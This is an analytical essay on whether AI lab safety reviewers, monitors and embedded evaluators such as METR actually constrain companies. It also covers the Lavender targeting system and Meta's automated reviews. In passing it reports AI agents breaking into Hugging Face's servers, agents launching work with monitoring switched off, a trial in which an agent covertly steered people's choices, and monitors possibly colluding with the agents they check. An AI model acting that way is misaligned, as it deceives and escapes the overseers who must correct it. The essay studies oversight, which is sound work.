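The lack of AI legislation from the US Congress is weak evidence that safety teams helped companies avoid regulation, because Congress rarely passes anything. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than 150 AI bills came before a single recent Congress and none became law. Altman had asked for regulation in 2023, and more than 60 senators attended private forums on the subject, which led to a policy framework but no legislation. The companies' reputations may still have contributed to this outcome.

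Senators did not trust the companies enough to protect them from state laws, either. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost by 99 votes to 1.

California is a better test because its legislature passed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role*, written while the bill was pending, described the largest AI companies as among its fiercest opponents in private. Readers of the essay brought up a letter Anthropic had just sent about the bill. One reader had heard from people in Washington and Europe that Anthropic was more hostile to regulation in private than in public, but those people would not go on the record, so this is little more than hearsay. Many things other than the companies' safety policies could also have led to the veto.

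SB 53, the law California adopted afterwards, is close to what the essay had warned against, because it holds companies to frameworks they largely write themselves. Critics can argue that the companies' voluntary policies gave politicians an easy substitute for a stricter law, while defenders can reply that the stricter law had already failed and that without those policies there would have been nothing to turn into a legal duty. Deciding between these views would require knowing whether legislators who wanted more than SB 53 settled for it because the frameworks reassured them.

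Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and now wants binding rules, so the company has not simply used its reputation to keep legislators away. The legislative principles he proposed in November 2026 include a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

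In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is not reassured by such proposals. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself and to entrusting Amodei with so much power. A reputation for safety may therefore do more to help a company influence legislation than to prevent legislation.

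Researchers could test part of this by describing the same risky model to two groups of voters, mentioning the company's safety team to only one group, and comparing how many people in each want legal limits. This would measure voters' first reactions, but legislators hear from lobbyists for months.

### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's care about safety has helped its staff justify racing to themselves.

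Two Anthropic employees who work on safety publicly agreed with much of this and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported all three statements.

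By 13 September, Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's had when Leike left OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon had also made a sacrifice that people could understand. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. But after leaving, he could no longer see from the inside what Anthropic did, and Forlini (2026) complained that he never explained what people were supposed to do about the danger.

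The News International argues that Congress had ignored earlier warnings but took this one seriously because Hubinger, Anthropic's own alignment lead, confirmed it within hours. The newspaper links the episode to a bill from Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk.

This is hard to fully believe because the article appeared four days after the resignation, and three senators are unlikely to have started and agreed on a bill in that time. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, which must have worried legislators. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for ways to slow automated AI development.

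The warnings' effect on the companies is just as hard to isolate. Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and within days published his essay calling for a slower pace. But Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over several months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported voluntary slowdowns and binding rules two days before Coxon resigned. The warnings may have influenced the timing and boldness of Amodei's essay more than his views.

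Neither warning appears to have stopped a training run. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and it told reporters so on the day Coxon resigned. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites both Coxon and Hubinger and argues that control requires someone with the authority to stop a system in time, and that the ability to warn is not enough.

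Still, Hubinger's statement fits poorly with the perceived-safety argument, according to which safety staff reassure the public. As the head of a safety team, Hubinger alarmed the public with more credibility than an outsider could have had. Cotton-Barratt had suggested in 2024 that good safety work might sometimes make a lab look less safe.

A critic could answer that even the alarm helped Anthropic. A company whose staff may say in public that its product could kill everyone looks unusually honest, and its chief executive, Amodei, could agree with them and keep building. The commentator paddo took Amodei's agreement as proof that the disagreement "was never about the facts". Coxon seems to have expected this suspicion, since he wrote that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt".

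Coxon is also an imperfect example of a reviewer who leaves. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a safety researcher, but he built models and did not review them. He could have resigned in the same way from a lab with no safety team, whereas Hubinger's admission about the state of the company's alignment plans could not have come from such a lab, at least not with the same authority.

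Remmelt had told Shiller that whistleblowing was the crux, because if safety staff exposed bad engineering practices, their presence at the labs might be good on balance. He wanted employees to reveal specific failures, such as a company not testing a model for the uses it advertised. The warnings of September 2026 only partly meet that standard. Hubinger and Marks described a general danger and the lack of a solution, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors.

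Employees would need much more courage to reveal such a failure than to share a fear about the future, and even sharing a fear made many of them nervous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the July statement's signatures, saved when there were 1,134. Nearly a quarter were anonymous, although Amodei endorsed nearly all of the statement's requests two months later.

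## When does review become a rubber stamp, and how could an outsider tell?

A review is a rubber stamp if its outcome does not depend on the merits of the proposal. Reviewers rarely have to be corrupt for this to happen. They may have more cases than they have time for, or software may do the work in their place. Several people may each sign a document because they assume someone else has read it. Or the reviewers may work carefully while someone above them lowers the standard. In each case, outsiders mostly see a long run of approvals, which a good reviewer can also produce.

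### Twenty seconds per target

In the first weeks of the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence reportedly had a list of up to 37,000 suspected militants. A machine-learning system called Lavender had produced it by rating almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. This account comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that relied on six anonymous intelligence officers.

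In earlier wars, officers had spent a long time building a case against each of a few dozen senior commanders. About two weeks into this one, they checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. They only had to check that the target was a man, because the groups' armed wings had no women, and they could usually do this by listening to the target's voice. An officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

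At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, it would take more than 4,600 shifts. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants, and the check would have caught hardly any of them. B. said the usual mistake was to identify someone who had been given a Hamas member's phone, such as a son or an older brother, who would pass a check that the target was male.

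Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill, but sources told Abraham that the army had fixed the acceptable number in advance, at 15 or 20 for each junior militant. One officer said the army's international law department had never before given "sweeping approval" for so high a number. If so, lawyers took part by approving a whole category of strikes, which left nobody to weigh each individual case. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that the New York Times confirmed the figure of 20.

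The Israeli military (IDF) denies most of this. It told the Guardian that the system was just a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that commanders assessed each strike's expected harm separately. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That last denial is hard to accept because Human Rights Watch (2024) found a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

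How officers used the tool is less certain. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where they relied on it, and Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the army was describing the intended process, while the officers were describing what happened in practice. Elliott also notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

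Elliott also found it implausible that the lawyers had time to review targets carefully. In the first 100 hours, the air force struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour, and he guessed that about ten lawyers were on duty at once. But his figures give each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, far more than the Baghdad headquarters with the table tennis paddles sometimes allowed. They also cover the days before the army reportedly let officers rely on Lavender, so they cannot confirm B.'s account of it.

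B. defended the system in one respect. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument for consulting a machine, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked for the mistakes the officers knew it made.

### Software as the reviewer

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that AI would soon carry out up to 90 per cent of Meta's product reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to consider whether a new feature might invade users' privacy, harm minors or spread falsehoods before it could reach billions of users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.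 The team itself would verify that it had met the requirements and decide whether to ask for a human review.

Automated review need not be a rubber stamp, since software could block every feature with a certain privacy fault more reliably than a tired person could. The weakness of Meta's plan is that the software relies on what a team writes about its own product, and Meta judges the team partly by how quickly it launches. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that such self-assessments had sometimes turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Engineers who fill in the same form every month will soon learn which answers get a quick approval, but a human reviewer can ask about something the form leaves out.

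Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited the decisions no human had assessed. But its documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. The audits could be a real safeguard if the auditors picked cases at random and checked each product against its team's answers.

Current and former employees said that Meta's agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had required privacy reviews since 2012. If the agency checked only whether a review had taken place, an instant decision might satisfy it, much as the existence of a complaints procedure satisfied many judges in employment cases. Decisions about European users, who have stricter legal protection, were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

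### AI agents that check AI agents

AI labs are automating review on a much larger scale, because AI agents now do much of their work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, uses "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of a lab's research to its agents. First the agents do the work, then they review each other's work, and finally they decide what to do next. Handoff is complete when no human takes part in any of these steps, which the companies expect to happen in 2027 or 2028.

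The transfer of review from people to AI systems is well advanced. Automated monitors read the records of what Anthropic's agents do and flag roughly 100,000 records a week as possibly harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records, and people look at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, people see roughly one record in every one or two million.

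Reviewing fifty may be enough if the filter picks the right ones, since people don't need to check every minor case. But whether it does is uncertain, because Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. The monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents they check, or even collude with them, a risk that Meta's questionnaire did not pose.

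A sudden incident would make things worse. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that staff would need about two years at the present rate to review 5,000 flags from such an incident, although they accept that staff could work faster in an emergency. Starting a review quickly also doesn't guarantee a quick decision. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

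As labs automate more of a project, their incentive to remove the remaining people grows. Suppose a project has five human steps of two hours each, and an agent could do any of them almost instantly. Automating the first step saves a fifth of the project's time, but once only two human steps are left, automating one saves half of the time that remains. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

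Humans still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they may do little more than confirm what an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly trying to promote. How alarming that figure is depends on how often people would have chosen the same options without the agent.

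### Approval by several departments

In 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

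Five reviewers can be more likely to miss a mistake than one careful reviewer if each assumes that the others are reading closely. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would notice a bad passage 60 per cent of the time and miss it 40 per cent of the time. Five such reviewers, working independently, would all miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But if each relies on the others, and so notices the passage only 10 per cent of the time, all five would miss it 59 per cent of the time.

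Meta later called the passage an error, which would fit if nobody had read it properly, but the approvers may also have read it and accepted it. A lawyer might have checked only whether the rules were legal, and an engineer only whether a chatbot could follow them. In any of these cases, the approvers signed off on the passage, and Meta removed it only after a news agency asked about it.

The signatures did not protect Meta's reputation either. Senator Markey listed the departments in an angry letter to the company and singled out the chief ethicist. An ethicist's approval may reassure people until they see what the ethicist approved, but then it makes the decision look deliberate.

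### When the standard moves

Reviewers can apply a rule faithfully and still lose their influence if someone else changes the rule. B. told Abraham that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people had a high enough Lavender rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A man rated just below the threshold on Monday could become a target on Tuesday, although nobody had learned anything new about him. B. said the permitted number of civilian deaths also changed. It fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a house with a whole family inside, and then rose again.

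AI companies can change their standards openly, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The old version required stricter safeguards in cases of doubt, as with Claude Opus 4. In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead. It could therefore treat two models with identical test results differently because a rival released a model in between.

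There is a reasonable case for such a clause. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a company that pauses alone could lose years of work while the world becomes no safer. A rule with openly stated exceptions may also be better than a strict one that managers intend to ignore. Critics can answer that a safeguard against competitive pressure is of little use if it lapses when that pressure becomes strong, much as *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role* predicted.

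The revised policy is weaker in that it leaves the company freer to go ahead, but it also makes the company explain itself more often, through regular Risk Reports. It also gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a limited veto.

Outsiders can detect this kind of change more easily than the others, provided the company publishes its policy. They can apply the old and new rules to the test results of a model the company has already released. If the old rule would have required a delay and the new one would not, the company has loosened its standard, however carefully its reviewers work.

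### Fifty approvals out of fifty

An outsider who cannot watch reviewers at work may be tempted to judge them by how often they say no. Suppose a lab's safety committee has approved all 50 proposals that came before it. A rubber stamp always produces this record. A real reviewer who refuses a share $r$ of proposals produces it with probability

$$(1-r)^{50},$$

assuming that the proposals are independent of one another.

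A reviewer who refuses 10 per cent of proposals would approve 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A rubber stamp, which approves everything, is about 194 times as likely to produce that record. A reviewer who refuses 2 per cent would produce it 36 per cent of the time, so a rubber stamp is less than 3 times as likely to do so. An outsider who started with even odds and saw 50 straight approvals should be over 99 per cent sure of a rubber stamp if the alternative is a reviewer who refuses 10 per cent, but only 73 per cent sure if the alternative is one who refuses 2 per cent.

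Which rate applies depends on how many weak proposals staff drop or fix before the committee sees them. Outsiders don't know that number, and it is probably highest where staff respect the reviewer most. So the most effective reviewers may have the records that look most like rubber-stamping. Rumsfeld's unbroken run of approvals in 2003 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

A reply to Elliott's article suggests that refusal rates may be very low. Its writer, a former judge advocate, took part in thousands of reviews of possible targets. He very often raised concerns, but recalled only "several occasions" when they averted a mistake that would have killed civilians. If a conscientious lawyer stops half a per cent of strikes, there is a 78 per cent chance that 50 in a row will be approved, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from such a run.

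A longer record helps only slowly. It takes 149 consecutive approvals to favour a rubber stamp by 20 to 1 over a reviewer who refuses 2 per cent of releases. A lab that made ten important release decisions a year would need about 15 years to reach that number, and by then it would presumably have replaced the committee, the policy and the models several times.

Refusals can mislead too. The officers who checked that Lavender's targets were men would have rejected any woman on the list, so they may not have approved every target, even though they could not catch the most common mistakes. A company could also send its committee a few hopeless proposals to turn down. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that frequent stops may mean that reviewers are vigilant or that the people submitting plans do poor work.

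### Planting a flaw

A rubber stamp approves proposals whatever their merits, so a better test is to change the merits and see whether the outcome changes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that labs should plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For important decisions, they suggest having agents submit bad proposals and counting how many of those proposals people override. Managers in American airport security already test screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens.

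Testing a reviewer with ten deliberately planted flaws would reveal more than examining 50 ordinary approvals. A reviewer who catches half of such flaws would miss all ten in only about one in a thousand such tests, while one who approves everything would miss all ten every time.

Labs could cheat by planting obvious flaws or by telling reviewers that a test is coming. Even an honest test probably overstates how much reviewers catch, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. An outsider should therefore choose the flaws and the timing. The method suits routine checks better than rare decisions. A lab could hardly ask its chief executive to decide whether to release a model that doesn't exist, but it could change one result in a draft risk assessment and see whether anyone asked about it.

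Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it has already run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But it has also identified a real gap, since no lab has published a comparable test of the people who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

### Decisions that changed

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish records a communications department could not easily invent. A lab that claims someone inside it can say no should name the person who owns each important decision, state when the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can check, and show that somebody has used or tested that power. If nobody has, the lab should say so.

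They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative measure. Counting these would include the smaller bombs and added safeguards that a count of refusals misses, and credit the former judge advocate for the concerns he often raised. But a lab could inflate the number by recording trivial objections or by writing a weak first draft so that reviewers have something to correct. The record should therefore describe each change, such as a delay, a new safeguard or a cancellation. It should also show that the challenge came before the decision, because a lab could log objections afterwards as evidence that it had listened.

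The number also has the same weakness as the approval rate. If engineers bring only well-prepared proposals because they know what a reviewer will ask, few decisions will change at the final meeting. A fall in the number could therefore mean that the reviewer has lost influence or that proposals have improved. Planted flaws would help distinguish the two.

Naming the person who made a decision as its owner, instead of a committee, addresses the problem of several departments approving the same document. The record would also show whether the owner had overruled a warning. Companies could game this by naming someone junior, or by replacing the owner before anyone asks questions. Owners who fear blame may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge owners by how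 they reached a decision, not by how it turned out. They would also not publish the names of people who challenge a decision, so that a junior employee can object without being punished.

An outsider can check whether a lab has ever stopped a model or tested its ability to do so. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that someone there can stop a finished model, but not whether a safety reviewer could have done it against the executives' wishes. A lab that has never stopped anything could hold a drill in which it halts a training run. But it might choose a small, unimportant run, or write the conditions for a stop so narrowly that they never apply. A drill is better evidence if outside observers pick the run and the engineers who lose time have not agreed to it beforehand.

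Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each lab publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, to show whether review is keeping up. The team would have to define the check before starting. A widening gap would be a sign that the lab was building its next model before it had dealt with the problems of the last one. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by the company's agents, but they did not understand its significance until an audit in July. However, a lab could start timing the build late or declare the check complete too early, and a thorough review may take less time than a careless one.

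Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim to have shown that their measures work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The measures would also take effort to maintain, and a lab could end up keeping careful records without making better decisions. Still, a whistleblower can more easily contradict a false record of a particular decision than a general claim to take safety seriously.

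### What labs publish now

Labs publish useful figures, but each lab chooses which ones to publish. Anthropic discloses enough to work out how few of its agents' records people read, and it says people almost always read those records within a week. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors pass between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions to people for review. OpenAI also publishes reports on individual incidents, including some in which its agents launched work with the monitoring switched off. These reports are more convincing than a list of approvals because they embarrass the company.

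The companies' policies identify some of the decision-makers, but neither Pistillo and colleagues nor Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a lab that publishes how many decisions changed after a reviewer's challenge. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as its agents take on more research, but has not yet said which ones.

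Pistillo and colleagues want the American government to set a common standard and to have outsiders verify the companies' figures. Some of those figures would go to officials in confidence, so journalists and rival researchers could not check what the officials accept. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the evidence private but publish that a decision was made, who made it and whether anyone had challenged it. That would reveal few technical secrets, and a lab could start without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

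## Do outside evaluators placed inside a lab have more effect?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with close to an employee's access. In 2026, they told the public things about Anthropic that nobody could have worked out from its own publications. There is much less evidence that they have changed what the company does. They have no power to stop a model's training or release, and they are not known to have delayed either.

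### What the evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator usually gets a nearly finished model and tries to make it misbehave. Amodei's September essay asked for people who would also check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying it, and talk directly to employees.

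Anton Leicht, who wants permanent oversight of this kind on the government's behalf, argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions inside the company and are hard to trace to a particular product. Suppose engineers decide in March to reward a model for finishing tasks whether or not it asked for permission. A tester who receives the model in September may notice that it acts without permission, but by then the company has spent six months and a great deal of computing power on it. An evaluator at the March meeting could have objected when it was easier to change course.

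Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from a common pool or from governments. Neither source of funding exists yet.

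METR's team started on different terms in October. Six of its staff have desks and laptops at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Under the publication rules quoted by Dmytro Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

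METR has fairly strong power to publish but no power to delay or stop anything. Its influence depends on executives caring what it thinks, or what other people will think after reading its reports.

Other companies have promised less, or at least less specifically. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which OpenAI, Google and Meta joined Anthropic, and which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,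 spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

A three-week visit can find faults in a monitoring system but is too short to follow a model from its first training run to its release. Longer stays have a weakness too, because evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI's dismissals that October may have made its staff more wary of talking.

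### A survey of sixteen employees

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before its staff were given desks at the company. The most revealing review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field it said it understood best, and treated a model's ability to automate that field as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields.

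By then, Anthropic's models had passed most of its tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest likelihood employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand, so sixteen reassuring answers would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR also objected to the survey's framing, because employees learned from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level. Five employees at first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR saw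 no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of them.

Anthropic's report stated that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also disputed part of the reasoning, pointing out that AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments, even if people still chose the direction.

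METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use outside Anthropic, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

This is a sensible way to judge a model that is already on sale. But much of the reassurance came from the months after release, so an evaluator could not have had it beforehand. The review began on 6 March, after Opus 4.6 was released, and appeared on 8 May, so it could not have affected the release decision. METR noted that the review's conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, also concerned Opus 4.6 after its release.

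The May review probably improved Anthropic's report. METR published one version that judged the report as it stood and another that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version drops two of METR's objections, including the one about the missing answer. Publishing both lets outsiders see what METR had achieved, which they could not have seen from only a corrected report and a mild review.

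At that time Anthropic could still veto the whole review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing, even though the review called its evidence inadequate. That is to its credit, but METR agreed with the company about the risk, and a review concluding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would have been a harder test.

### Twice as fast, with much of the evidence missing

The first major result from closer access came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing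 power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. On that scale, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

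The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer in its analysis. That might mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but with substantial uncertainty here too.

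Readers can do little to narrow these ranges themselves because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden information.

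The two ends of METR's range would place very different demands on a safety team. At 1.3 times the old rate, a year of work brings about 16 months' worth of the earlier progress, and the team might keep up by hiring. At three times the old rate, a year brings three years' worth. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment about where in that range the actual rate probably falls.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also hard to assess, because it is both a safety reason and a commercial one. A description of a technique that makes research faster would help reckless and careful competitors alike, and Anthropic would want to keep it from both. Sharing secrets with outsiders also carries a real security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

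For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the list of categories it has since described. These redactions are therefore not a fair test of the terms announced in October. METR's next reports should show whether it can publish more evidence under the narrower terms.

METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. On the same day, the company published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined its August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

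Part of the evidence came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. It added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

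Anthropic's public statement accurately summarised its best guess but left out how close that guess was to two. Only someone who had read both the public statement and the private report could point this out. Access to the private report may have mattered more here than working inside the lab, since METR had received confidential material for its reviews long before October.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment had persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This does not fit the suspicion that embedded evaluators exist to reassure people, because a company seeking reassurance would be unlikely to choose that result.

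### Did any decision change?

The clearest change in Anthropic's conduct came from a smaller exercise. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic in March looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents, and that some of those weaknesses have since been fixed. METR described them as new, though Anthropic might eventually have found them itself. Such fixes count as constraint, but they were a small burden on Anthropic and did not require it to give up a product.

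The evidence that the reviews had an effect is weaker. The May review changed, or was about to change, the wording of a report. The November review disputed how Anthropic had classified models from 15 July, but it came out 113 days after that date. If METR is right that progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks produced roughly as much progress as 32 weeks would have a year or two earlier. Anthropic's staff probably no longer considered the disputed models the most important.

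METR may have influenced executives in conversation before it published anything. Its staff were in the building when Amodei published the September essay, whose first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. But Amodei already had access to the same internal figures. An evaluator who confirms what a chief executive already believes may strengthen an argument inside the company, but this is almost impossible to detect from outside.

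Anthropic had not changed its written rules by 2 December, when it updated its page on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and still listed the July version as the latest. That was less than four weeks after METR's review, so it is only weak evidence that the company ignored the finding about the threshold. A better test will be whether Anthropic accepts METR's reading in the next Risk Report or explains why it disagrees, and above all whether it deploys a model differently as a result.

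Six people may also be too few. METR put about 27 person-weeks of work into its assessment, at a company running about 30,000 AI agents at once. SE Gyges objects to METR's small staff, social ties and lack of authority. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

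Hiring more people would help only if they knew what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that access alone does not make an evaluation credible, because evaluators use inconsistent methods and their results are hard to compare. Her example was the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. A weaker model with a better harness may outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model can badly underestimate what the company's agents can do.

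### The comparison with bank examiners

Regulators' examiners work inside the largest American banks for long periods, reading internal documents and talking to managers. Amodei's comparison is good in that respect. A visitor who sees a bank's books once a year can miss a risky loan portfolio that someone attending its meetings would notice.

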